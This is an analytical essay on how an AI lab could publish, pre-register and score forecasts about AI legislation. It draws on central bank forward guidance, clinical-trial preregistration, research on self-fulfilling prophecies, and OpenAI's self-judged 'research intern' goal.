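Sutherland measured the effect of guidance by combining the records of the eight central banks with monthly surveys of professional forecasters in twelve countries from 1990 to 2020. Sutherland arranged the data so that each announcement came before the forecasts it might have influenced, and allowed for other causes, such as changes in the policy rate, bond purchases and the forecasters' changing views of the economy.

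When a central bank changed its guidance, forecasters moved their one-year interest rate forecasts in the direction the bank intended, but by only 0.05 percentage points on average, a fifth of the usual 0.25-point rate change. Sutherland calls this surprisingly small, since new guidance sometimes implies several such changes. Promises appeared to have a much larger effect, but banks have made so few of them that the estimate is uncertain.

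Sutherland found no meaningful difference between guidance that gave a date, guidance that gave economic conditions and guidance in general terms. Central banks often combined two or three of these types in the same statement, so the finding doesn't show that wording is unimportant.

The forecasters took account of what a central bank said it would do, but they gave no weight to its forecasts of inflation and growth and relied entirely on their own. If legislators treat the lab in the same way, they will pay attention to its release date and ignore its 30% forecast. However, professional forecasters have their own models of the economy, while few legislators have a model of how likely their colleagues are to pass an AI law. Legislators may therefore rely more on the lab's forecast than the forecasters did on the banks'.

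People can also misread the reason for an announcement. Philippe Andrade and Filippo Ferroni studied this by looking at how markets moved when the European Central Bank made announcements. When expected interest rates fell, investors had probably taken the announcement as bad news about the economy (a Delphic reading) if expected inflation also fell, and as a promise of support (an Odyssean reading) if expected inflation rose. Andrade and Ferroni found both readings, with opposite effects on what people expected for the economy. Sutherland's results suggest that the bad-news effect is generally unimportant, but they come from monthly surveys, which may miss reactions that market prices capture.

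If a lab announces a delay, some legislators may see it as restraint and worry less, while others may take it as a sign of danger.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Central banks set the policy rate, but they aren't good at predicting it far ahead. In a 2011 study, Charles Goodhart and Wen Bin Lim found that New Zealand's published rate forecasts were excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the quarter after that and useless from then on. A bank chooses its rate in response to the economy, so it can't predict its own choice better than it can predict the economy.

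The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) later collected examples of what central banks had told the public, and the table compares those statements with what the banks did.

| Central bank | What it told the public | First rate increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Zealand | In March 2020, that it would hold its rate for at least a year | October 2021 |
| Canada | In October 2020, that it did not expect the conditions for an increase until 2023; in April 2021, the second half of 2022 | March 2022 |
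| United States | In early 2021, that its median official expected no increase until after 2023 | March 2022 |
| Australia | In February 2021, that it expected no increase until 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |
| Sweden | From November 2021 to February 2022, that it expected the first increase in 2024 | April 2022 |
| Euro area | In late 2021, that the conditions for an increase were unlikely to arise in 2022 | July 2022 |

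Only New Zealand's central bank kept to its guidance, which covered just one year. Sweden's central bank raised its rate about three months after predicting that it would wait until 2024. The other errors were all in the same direction, but the same worldwide rise in inflation surprised all the banks, so the errors are not five separate pieces of evidence against central bankers.

The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts also adjusted slowly. According to Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, one measure of US inflation rose from 1.4% in December 2020 to 3.5% by mid-2021, and officials' median forecast followed it upward meeting after meeting. Their forecasts for 2022 and 2023 then turned out too high. Kevin Warsh, who became Federal Reserve chairman in May 2026, blames this partly on policymakers who treat their forecasts as commitments and so delay changing course.

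### Australia's "promise" of low rates until 2024

In March 2020 there were credible predictions that tens of thousands of Australians could die, and that unemployment would rise well beyond 10% without government support. The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) cut its policy rate to 0.25% and, without giving a date, said it would not raise the rate until Australia was making progress toward full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%.

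On the same day, the RBA set a target of about 0.25% for the interest rate on three-year government bonds, which it would maintain by buying bonds. The market rate fell by 0.24 percentage points that day, to 0.34%. The RBA's *Review of the Yield Target* explains that the target reinforced the guidance, because three-year rates would stay that low only if investors expected the policy rate to stay low for years.

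The RBA then added dates to its guidance. In October 2020, its governor said the bank did not expect to raise its rate for at least three years. The RBA also moved its target to a bond that matured in April 2024. In November it cut both the policy rate and the bond target to 0.1%. In February 2021 it said it did not expect to meet its conditions for raising the rate "until 2024 at the earliest," and it repeated this date for months.

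By late October 2021, inflation was higher than expected and investors no longer believed the RBA would wait until 2024 to raise its policy rate. The RBA bought A$1 billion of bonds on October 22 to defend its yield target, then stopped buying. The target bond's yield rose as high as 0.78% before the RBA abandoned the target on November 2. Even then, the governor said it was "still entirely possible" that the policy rate would not change until 2024. The RBA raised the rate in May 2022 and had raised it seven times in a row by November, according to The New Daily (2022).

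Many Australians felt the RBA had broken its word. The RBA's review of its guidance found that many people had interpreted it as "a promise" and that this did "considerable reputational damage," Banking Day reported. The guidance had always been conditional, but the condition was complicated, and repeating a date as simple as "2024" created what the review called "a strong anchor point," as ifa reported. The RBA's attempt to explain the condition made things worse. It said wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year, and many commentators concluded that it had a wage target.

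Careless listeners were only partly to blame for treating the date as a promise. The RBA was spending billions to keep the interest rate on a bond maturing in 2024 close to the policy rate, as it would have done if it had made a promise. The bond target also made the date hard to withdraw, because, as the RBA admits, bringing the date forward or dropping it while the target was in place would have significantly damaged the target's credibility.

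A review described by InvestorDaily suggested that the guidance and the bond target had also made the RBA less open to early signs of inflation. The guidance could have been partly self-defeating too. People who expect cheap credit until 2024 borrow and spend more, which pushes up prices and brings forward the date when the bank has to raise its rate. The RBA wanted more spending. But disrupted supplies also pushed up prices, so it's hard to say how much the guidance contributed.

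The RBA still thinks the guidance helped early in the pandemic by lowering borrowing costs and supporting confidence. The board knew the risks and accepted them to insure against an economic disaster. It now thinks it should have given more attention to the possibility that things would go well. It has decided not to publish forecasts of its policy rate. It won't always give guidance, and when it does, the guidance will usually be general and short-term. It may still give stronger guidance when its rate is close to zero.

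The public remembered the date and forgot the conditions. If the lab publishes "30%, assuming that we release on schedule and that no serious accident occurs," newspapers will likewise report only the 30%. The lab should expect readers to hold it to that number without the conditions.

### When markets repeat the forecast back

A published forecast can also reduce what the forecaster learns from others. In a 2002 model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, people want to be right about the economy but also want to match what others do. A central bank's statement helps them do both, because it tells them about the economy and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. People therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and give less weight to what they know themselves. Market prices then contain less of the private knowledge that the bank would like to learn.

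Suppose the bank forecasts a policy rate of 3% at the end of next year, while investors' own information points to 4%. If investors put 90% of the weight on the bank's forecast, the market rate will be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% = 3.1%. The bank might take this as confirmation of its forecast.

A bank that knew the weights could work backward to the 4%, but a small error in its estimate of how much investors trust its forecast would cause a large error in its estimate of what they know. If it thought investors gave its forecast 85% of the weight, it would calculate (3.1 − 0.85 × 3) / 0.15, or about 3.7%. If it thought the weight was 95%, it would get 5%.

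Federal Reserve Chairman Warsh said in June 2026 that policymakers are "being blind" to their most important source of information when markets only repeat the Fed's own words. He has given this as a reason for offering less guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) also records his hope that investors will study the economy instead of asking how the central bank will respond to it.

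Other economists doubt that silence would help. Lars Svensson replied to Morris and Shin's 2002 paper that public information does harm in their model only if it is much less accurate than private information. He thought this unlikely for a central bank. Loretta Mester, formerly president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that policymakers can't learn what investors think about the economy unless investors know how policymakers would respond to it. Otherwise policymakers couldn't tell whether market rates rose because investors expect higher inflation or only because they expect a stricter central bank.

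Mester was commenting on a poll of finance experts in the Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach*. The center asked whether substantially less guidance under Warsh would measurably improve how financial markets function over his four-year term. With answers weighted by the experts' confidence, 12% agreed, 31% were uncertain and 56% disagreed.

Svensson's reply is less reassuring for the lab, because legislators and lobbyists probably know much more about the votes for a licensing law than the lab's forecasting team does. The lab's figure could easily be less accurate than their own estimates. If journalists and prediction-market traders copy the lab's 30%, the team may mistake the copies for independent estimates. It can avoid this by asking outsiders for their estimates before it publishes its own.

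### The Federal Reserve says less

At Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June 2026, the committee that sets the policy rate removed the forward-looking language from its statement. The change has become a test of what happens when an institution stops publishing guidance. The committee still published the dot plot, but Fortune (2026) reported that only 18 officials submitted forecasts, because Warsh abstained.

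Investors looked for guidance anyway. At the press conference, a reporter said that nine officials' dots implied a rate increase by the end of the year, and that markets had taken this as forward guidance. Warsh answered that his colleagues had written their forecasts in pencils "with the big erasers." In September the committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point.

In October the Federal Reserve left its policy rate unchanged at 3.75% to 4%. Its *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) contains no forecast of the rate. Warsh said only that information arriving over the coming period would help the committee decide where it wanted the rate to be.

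Guidance now reaches the public less formally. Sahm (2026), in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed*, advises readers to ignore the committee's statement and minutes and to follow the speeches of John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On September 29 Williams gave what Sahm considers clear and accurate guidance. A month later Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond bank, said on the radio that the committee had signaled a gradual approach in September. Sahm found no such signal in the September statement, press conference or minutes.

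The same could happen at a lab that keeps its forecast private. Investors will still want to know what it expects, and they may piece together an answer from a lobbyist's remark or an executive's interview. That answer could be less accurate than the forecast, and people with friends at the lab would hear it first.

Critics of Warsh also worry about accountability. American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* quotes Don Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, who thinks the public and Congress need to understand how the Fed might respond to new data. Economists interviewed by The Journal said that guidance can calm markets during a financial crisis, so a crisis would be a harder test of Warsh's approach. A task force is reviewing how the Fed communicates, and Warsh expects it to propose changes. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) lists its leaders as Peter Fisher and two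 former central bank heads, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King.

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think the Federal Reserve should publish more about its reasoning. They would link each official's interest rate forecast to that official's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth, and name the official. Readers could then see how each official responds to small changes in the economy. The Fed already collects these forecasts but waits five years to publish the links between them. For rarer events, such as a financial panic, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz would add scenarios that show what officials would do. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, and the economists Bordo, Levin and Levy have also proposed publishing scenarios.

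### "Dials" for the spread of AI

In May 2026, Anthropic published research questions for the Anthropic Institute, its group that studies AI's effects on the world (Anthropic, 2026). In one, it describes the policy rate and forward guidance as "dials" that central banks use to moderate inflation. It asks whether AI companies, acting as an industry and in partnership with government, might have similar dials to control how fast AI spreads through each sector of the economy, and whether using them would clearly benefit the public.

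Central banks get their mandates from elected politicians. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, so anyone can compare its results with those goals. AI companies have no such mandate for how fast AI should reach hospitals or accounting firms. Anthropic expects the institute's research to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit, but Anthropic chose that mission itself. Hospital patients and junior accountants, who have no vote on the matter, might want AI to spread at very different speeds.

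AI companies do have instruments, such as delaying a release, raising prices, limiting how much each customer uses a model or restricting it to certain kinds of customer. In one respect these are more precise than the policy rate, because a company could in principle slow sales to accounting firms without affecting hospitals. The policy rate affects the whole economy at once and unevenly. In June, Warsh described monetary policy as somewhat restrictive for housing but said he would struggle to say the same of financial markets.

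Competition makes those instruments much weaker for AI labs. Nobody else can set the Federal Reserve's policy rate, but an accounting firm that can't buy a model from one lab can buy one from another or download an open-weight model. Guidance would be weaker for the same reason. If one lab announced that it would not sell to accountants for two years, accountants would have little reason to expect AI to reach their profession any later.

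The Federal Reserve also answers to Congress, which created it and can change it. Sahm describes how political pressure has made the bank more open. In 1993 Representative Henry González pushed its chairman, Alan Greenspan, into releasing meeting transcripts with a five-year delay. Bernanke held the first regular press conference in April 2011, after a political backlash that included a letter from Republican leaders. An AI lab, by contrast, can stop publishing forecasts that embarrass it, unless a law or a contract requires it to continue.

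An industry-wide version would avoid the competition problem but would raise an antitrust one, because the law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

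These are allegations, and several executives can support the same policy without agreeing to coordinate. But the lawsuit shows why labs can't copy forward guidance directly. A central bank wants its statements to change what every lender charges. If a lab's statements affected every lab's release dates, a plaintiff could present them as evidence of collusion. A lab takes little risk by announcing that it will release its own model on March 1. It takes more by announcing that it will wait until September if its rivals do the same, because that sounds like an offer. Government involvement might reduce the legal risk if a law authorized the arrangement, and it would also supply some of the missing mandate.

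Central banks are therefore a much better guide to publishing forecasts than to controlling an industry. A single lab can learn from the RBA's mistakes even though it has none of the RBA's powers.

### Choosing what to publish

The executives of the invented lab have four main options for the licensing forecast. The table's entries are judgments based mostly on what happened to central banks.

| Option | What outsiders learn | Main danger |
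| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the forecast private | Only rumors and hints | Well-connected people learn it first, and nobody can check it |
| Publish one number | The overall chance of the law, 30% | Readers drop the assumptions and treat the number as a settled view |
| Publish conditional scenarios | The chance is 35% after an on-schedule release and 15% after a delay | Readers quote only one scenario, or see a delay as a political tactic |
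| Make a promise | What the lab will do, if they believe it | Conditions change and the lab has to break its word or do something harmful |

Secrecy is the best choice when publishing a forecast could be strongly self-fulfilling. US bank supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a poor rating could start a run. If the lab's team can't rule out a reaction that strong, it shouldn't publish a figure. Secrecy also makes sense while the executives are still choosing a release date, since an investor could use the forecasts to infer which date they favor. But the lab has to keep the forecast from everyone. If its lobbyists show the 30% only to friendly legislators, those legislators will react to it while everyone else can't check it.

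A single published number is easy to understand and score. But, like a dot in the dot plot, it doesn't show whether a change in the number came from the legislature or from the lab's own plans.

Conditional scenarios solve that problem. If the lab's figures stay at 35% and 15% when it announces a delay, readers know that only its plans have changed. Moessner and colleagues note that when a central bank ties its guidance to stated economic conditions, the public can similarly tell whether the bank has changed its view of the economy or its preferences.

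They will also see that a delay would cut the chance of the law by more than half. A legislator who supports licensing may then treat any delay as a maneuver and push harder for the law. Then 15% would be too low, and the team would need to allow for this reaction before publishing the scenarios. Keeping the scenarios secret wouldn't remove the lab's motive to delay, which legislators could probably guess without the figures.

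The RBA's experience suggests some rules for presenting scenarios. The lab should give them equal prominence and leave out the overall 30%, because readers would remember that number and forget the rest. The RBA concentrated on the danger of a weak recovery and was slow to prepare for a strong one, so the lab should include at least one scenario far from its main forecast, such as a serious accident that raises the chance of the law to 70%. The lab should also decide in advance when it will update the figures, so that an update doesn't look like an emergency.

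The lab can sensibly promise only what it controls. It can't promise that the legislature will reject a licensing law, and it would be unwise to promise a release date two years in advance, because central banks have predicted their own decisions badly that far ahead. It could promise not to release the model until it passes a named set of safety tests. Because that promise sets a condition instead of a date, it would still make sense if the tests took longer than expected.

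Even a promise like this may need an exception, for example if the lab has to release a security tool quickly during a cyberattack. Moessner and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which an escape clause improves a central bank's promise, as long as the shock to the economy is not too large. The lab should write the exception into the promise at the start and name the people who can invoke it. If it adds one later, readers will see a broken promise, as many Australians did in May 2022.

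This lab would probably do best to keep the forecast private until the executives have chosen a date, then publish the scenarios with a narrow promise about testing. It should plainly label which statements are predictions, such as "We expect to release on March 1," and which are promises, such as "We will not release before the model passes these tests." If the lab uses the same confident tone for both, readers will decide for themselves which statements it has to keep.

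## Registering a forecast and scoring it afterwards

Once the licensing law passes or fails, the lab's executives may remember having expected that outcome all along. Pre-registration means making a dated record of a forecast, its terms and the plan for judging it before anyone knows the outcome. Even an honest lab should do this, because outsiders can't check its honesty. The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) makes the same point about science in *Science and speculation*, arguing that everyone has biases and conflicts of interest, and that it is easier to verify that a scientist followed a specific rule, such as pre-registration, than that the scientist is virtuous.

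### What to record

The examples in the table are for the invented lab, assuming that it releases on schedule.

| What the lab records | Example | What could happen otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question | Will the legislature pass a law by March 1 of next year requiring a license for models like this one? | The lab counts a weaker disclosure law if that suits it |
| Who decides the answer | A named law professor with no shares in AI companies | The lab gives itself the benefit of the doubt |
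| The probability | 35% | The lab says it had thought the law "quite possible" |
| The lab's assumed decisions | Public release by March 1 at the announced price | The lab blames a bad forecast on a change of plan |
| Planned lobbying and publicity | $3 million to oppose the bill, and one launch event | Readers mistake the lab's influence for foresight |
| Who has seen the forecast | The team, five executives and two lobbyists, with dates | Nobody can tell who might have reacted to it |
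| The scoring plan | The Brier score of the first registered figure, compared with outsiders' scores | The lab chooses whichever measure makes it look best |

The professor will need instructions for awkward cases. The legislature might pass a law that the president vetoes, or one that requires licenses only for models larger than the lab's.

The scoring plan has to specify which forecast counts, because the team will probably update its first one. If the law passes, the original 35% scores about 0.42. An update to 97% on the morning of the vote scores 0.0009, but by then anyone following the news could have made the same forecast. The lab could score the first forecast, or score the forecast in place on the first day of each month and average the results.

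Most forecasters have no reason to record their lobbying plans, but for this lab, recording them may matter more than recording the probability. If the lab triples its lobbying budget in June, it should add a dated note and leave the original entry unchanged. The lab may not want its opponents to read any of this before the vote.

### Proving when a secret forecast existed

The lab can publish a cryptographic hash of a secret forecast now and use it later to prove that it made the forecast. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which is always 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work back from the string to the file, or write a second file that produces the same string.

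The lab writes its entry, calculates the hash and publishes the 64 characters somewhere it can't alter them afterwards, such as a newspaper notice. After the vote, it releases the file. Anyone can then calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the newspaper. A match shows that the lab had that exact file by the day the newspaper came out, but not that it believed the forecast.

Someone could work out a short forecast from its hash. If the file contained only the sentence "The chance of a licensing law is 35%," a journalist who guessed the wording could hash it with every percentage from 0 to 100 and find the match within a second. To prevent this, the lab can add a long random string to the file before hashing it, then release the string with the forecast.

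Secret forecasts also make it easy to cheat by disclosing only the ones that turned out well. The lab could publish two hashes, one for a forecast of 5% and one for 95%, and open only the better one after the vote. Its Brier score would be 0.0025 whatever the legislature did. It could also choose which forecasts to open across many subjects. Suppose the lab gives a 90% chance to each of 100 events that actually have a 50% chance. About 50 will happen, and if the lab opens only those files, all of them genuine and correctly dated, it will seem to have made about 50 confident forecasts without a miss.

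To rule this out, the lab should keep all its forecasts in one numbered public list, with the questions visible and only the figures and plans hidden. Readers would then notice two entries for the same question. The lab should also announce a date by which it will open every file, and accept the worst possible score, 1, for any file it doesn't open. It could still register extra forecasts elsewhere under another name, so readers should give no credit for forecasts that aren't on the list.

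### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Psychologists became more interested in registration after a leading journal published a series of experiments by Daryl Bem that appeared to show that people can see into the future, as *Study preregistration* recounts. Critics said the results could have come from questionable research practices, such as running several analyses, selecting data and choosing hypotheses after seeing the results. Many ordinary psychology studies used similar methods, so their findings were in doubt too. Similarly, a lab that informally predicts a licensing law, a disclosure law, a Senate hearing and a fall in public trust can later mention only the predictions that came true.

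Heart medicine provides evidence for registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials had been registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

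Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome at the end, almost half the trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after). Drug companies had supported 23 of the 25 later trials, but their support, if it had any effect, should have led to more favorable results. The possibility that there were fewer good new drugs to test is harder to dismiss. Since every trial after 2000 was registered and none before was, comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

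Many of these registrations also came late. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its researchers had registered it before publication, and 18 of the 25 trials had started before 2000, so some may have been registered when they were well under way. A lab that registers its licensing forecast in month eight, after a committee has voted, would deserve less credit than one that registers before the release.

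The drop to 8% may also be unusual. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome. This suggests that readers shouldn't expect registration to eliminate nine in ten successes.

Psychology journals have gone further with registered reports. The journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data, so neither side can make publication depend on an exciting result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary articles. A 96% success rate is implausible for honest tests of uncertain ideas, though part of the gap could come from researchers choosing registered reports for hypotheses they doubt,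 to be sure of publishing a negative result.

The differences are smaller in studies that also count ordinary preregistration, where no journal has promised to publish. *Preregistration in practice* summarizes two of them. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. The samples differ, so this is only weak evidence that a promise to publish adds something to registration. Such a promise would plausibly help, because a lab that only registers its forecast can still withhold the result, which it can't do with a registered report.

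People also depart from the plans they register. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers who submit a registered report may make only minor changes to the plan, and an editor has to approve them, though they can add analyses they thought of later. With ordinary preregistration, readers usually have to compare the plan with the finished paper to find out what changed. They would likewise have to compare a lab's registered forecast with its later report, unless someone outside the lab had agreed to check it.

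Some departures are unavoidable, particularly in research on AI. Cotra describes a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. The design failed when METR studied tools from late 2025, because developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. They didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI. The lab's assumptions could become outdated just as quickly over twelve months. If they do, the lab should record what changed and why, and report the score of the original forecast alongside any revised one.

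### True forecasts that hide their own faults

The lab has many ways to make its forecast come true, whereas researchers who have registered a heart trial have few honest ways to make the drug work. The lab can register an 80% chance that the law will pass, lobby until it does, and then have a genuine record of predicting it. Medical trials deal with a similar danger by blinding, or keeping doctors and patients from knowing who is getting the drug, but the lab can't avoid knowing its own forecast.

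King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that when a self-fulfilling forecast comes true, its success hides any mistakes behind it. People have a reason to look for mistakes only when a prediction fails, so the forecaster can be wrong without any sign of it.

In one example, two police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Because of a software bug, the predictions are essentially random. The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime there because more of them are watching, so the predictions look good at the end of the month. The second captain uses the predictions only to share out unpleasant shifts and doesn't change how many officers patrol each place. The predictions fail, and this captain looks for the fault. The first captain ends up trusting the software more,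 even though acting on its predictions distorted the crime figures.

That trust can reinforce itself, because the captain relies more heavily on the software and more of its predictions then come true. If the programmers also update the software with the distorted crime figures, its next predictions will be based on crime that its earlier ones caused the police to record. Legislators could make the same mistake with the lab. If the lab's first forecast of a law comes true because of its lobbying, they may defer to its second forecast, which would make that forecast easier to fulfill.

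King and Mertens distinguish two ways a prediction can fulfill itself, using the example of a teacher who hears that a certain pupil will do well. The teacher may set the pupil harder work, and the pupil may learn more. Or the teacher may grade the pupil's essays more generously, so that the prediction comes true although the pupil has learned nothing extra. A multiple-choice test would prevent generous grading but not the effect of harder work. Similarly, a precise question and an outside judge would stop the lab from stretching the definition of a licensing law, but not from lobbying.

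A controlled comparison could reveal the problem, as it did with the two captains, but it needs cases in which nobody acted on the forecast. Sometimes acting on a forecast removes the only chance to test it. King and Mertens describe doctors who withdraw life support because they predict that a patient in a coma will do badly. The patient dies, so the doctors never learn whether the prediction was right, yet they may become more confident in the test they used.

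### Warnings that look false because people heeded them

A good warning can look inaccurate afterwards because people acted on it. Suppose the lab warns 1,000 hospitals that hackers will use AI to attack them. It estimates that a hospital has a 20% chance of a serious attack within a year if it doesn't update its software, and a 2% chance if it does. Nearly all of them update. At the end of the year, 29 hospitals have suffered attacks, and critics point out that the lab talked about 20% but only about 3% were hit.

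King and Mertens see some value in a prediction that defeats itself, because its failure makes people look for what went wrong. In this case, though, people may wrongly conclude that the lab exaggerated and ignore its next warning, when the prediction failed only because the hospitals heeded it.

Because the lab gave separate figures for hospitals that updated their software and hospitals that didn't, an investigator can judge the warning better than the critics did. Suppose 950 hospitals updated and 19 of them were attacked (2%), while 10 of the 50 that didn't update were attacked (20%). The warning was accurate for both groups. If hackers had attacked only one of the 50, the investigator could conclude that the lab had probably exaggerated the risk. The comparison is imperfect because hospitals that skip updates may also have weak security in other ways.

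The lab also has to write down in advance what would count as heeding the warning. Otherwise it could excuse every false alarm by saying that people must have listened. In the open letter of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their warning would have been much easier to judge if they had stated how many attacks they expected on organizations that strengthened their defenses and how many on those that didn't.

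A warning about a single event allows no such comparison. If the lab publishes an 80% chance of a licensing law and alarmed opponents defeat the bill, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed calm. Even if the lab registers one figure for the case where opponents double their spending and another for the case where they don't, it can test only one of them.

### Scoring the lab against informed outsiders

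Suppose the lab decides that a license would hold back its smaller rivals, so it plans to lobby for the law instead of against it. Before the law passes, the lab registers an 80% chance that it will. A group of outside forecasters who don't know about the plan register 60%. A second group, who have read the plan but haven't seen the lab's figure, register 78%.

| Forecaster | Chance given to the law | Brier score when the law passes | Brier score if it had failed |
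| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Outsiders | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Outsiders told of the lobbying plan | 78% | 0.0484 | 0.6084 |

The lab beat the first group by 0.12. The second group, which had the same information as the first plus the lobbying plan, beat the first by 0.1116. About 93% of the lab's advantage therefore came from knowing what the lab was going to do. The remaining 0.0084 could reflect a better understanding of the legislature or just chance.

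The comparison is fair only if the lab, or preferably someone else, assigns the outsiders to the two groups at random. Otherwise the second group might contain better forecasters. The second group also has to see the whole plan. If the lab left out a private agreement with a committee chair, any advantage from the agreement would look like skill. After the vote, a checker could compare what the lab spent with what it had registered.

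The gap between 60% and 78% doesn't measure how much the lobbying achieved. Outsiders who read that the lab plans to spend heavily may raise their forecasts partly because they infer that the lab has good reason to think the law can pass. The comparison also doesn't remove the lab's incentive to push the law through.

The outcome of a single law can't show that anyone is a skilled forecaster. When there is only one event and it happens, whoever gave the highest probability always wins. Someone who knew nothing about politics and said 99% would have scored 0.0001 and beaten all three. If the law had failed, the uninformed outsiders would have come first.

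Showing that the lab forecasts better than outsiders would take many events. Suppose each law in a long series of similar, independent laws has a true chance of exactly 80%, and the lab always forecasts 80%. After about 64 laws, its expected lead over outsiders who always say 60% would be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Reaching that threshold against informed outsiders who always say 78% would take about 6,400 laws.

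The lab can build a record faster by registering forecasts about smaller events, such as committee votes, state bills and opinion polls. A good record on those would give some reason to trust its forecast of the licensing law, although a team that predicts committee votes well may still misjudge how a national legislature will handle a new kind of law.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In an October livestream, OpenAI (2025) shared what it called its internal goals for automating research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described plans to have, by September 2026, AI "research interns" that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers," and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the dates could be quite wrong. Sam Altman called the goals "plausible" and added that OpenAI had missed earlier goals "miserably."

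The Information called this a "very specific prediction." The dates were specific, but Pachocki and Altman presented the goal without a probability or a test for deciding whether OpenAI had met it. A definition came in March 2026, six months before the deadline, when The Decoder reported that Pachocki meant a system that could take over tasks that would occupy a person for a few days.

On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to what Pachocki had said in March, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have invented an easy standard at the last minute. But the new definition limited the tasks to well-defined ones, allowed a human to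 direct the work, and left out the original aim of speeding up OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said separately that its findings were consistent with many employees' impression that the tools were meaningfully accelerating research.

Much of the evidence concerned how much researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the research organization, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

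Those interventions don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction. But the definition doesn't specify how much help is too much, or what share of tasks an intern has to complete. Someone who expected an intern to finish most tasks alone could reach the opposite verdict from the same data. The verdict also depends on which tasks are counted. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's follow-up figures in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

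OpenAI therefore set the terms and judged the result. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics," and Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) compared this to a company grading its own homework. OpenAI was in the position of King and Mertens's teacher, who hopes the pupil will do well and also grades the essays. Gear Live thought the measurements were probably accurate, and the growth in agents' abilities is real. But when a goal is loosely defined, a judge with a stake in the result can conclude in good faith that it was met.

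Gear Live suggests watching how quickly OpenAI releases better models instead. That would be harder to manipulate but easy to misread, partly because a lab chooses its own release dates. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in the summer after a security incident, which would have made its research look slower for reasons unrelated to the quality of its agents.

OpenAI's goal was mainly a target rather than a forecast. Pachocki said the dates reflected how OpenAI plans and organizes its work, and a company can sensibly set a target that it expects to miss. A forecast needs a probability, and "plausible" could mean anything from 20% to 80%. If OpenAI had registered 90%, meeting the goal would have given it a Brier score of 0.01, but outsiders who knew its research plans and computing budget might have scored just as well. King and Mertens add that a "prediction" no longer works as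 a prediction when everyone understands it as a way to bring about the result.

OpenAI can still register a proper forecast for its second goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, toward which it reports "strong progress." For example, it could give a 60% chance that by the end of that month a system will complete at least half of 40 research projects without human help, with outside scientists choosing the projects and judging the results. It would keep March 2028 as the target for its staff and record, alongside the forecast, how much computing power it plans to use to meet that target.

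## External review and independent forecasts

Registration lets outsiders check what the lab forecast and when, but not whether its evidence supported the forecast. An external reviewer could check whether the team's polling, lobbying notes and assumptions justify the lab's figure, such as the 35% chance of a licensing law after an on-schedule release. An independent forecaster would estimate that chance from scratch. The lab could also move its own forecasters into a separate unit, so that executives with a stake in the forecast can't edit it.

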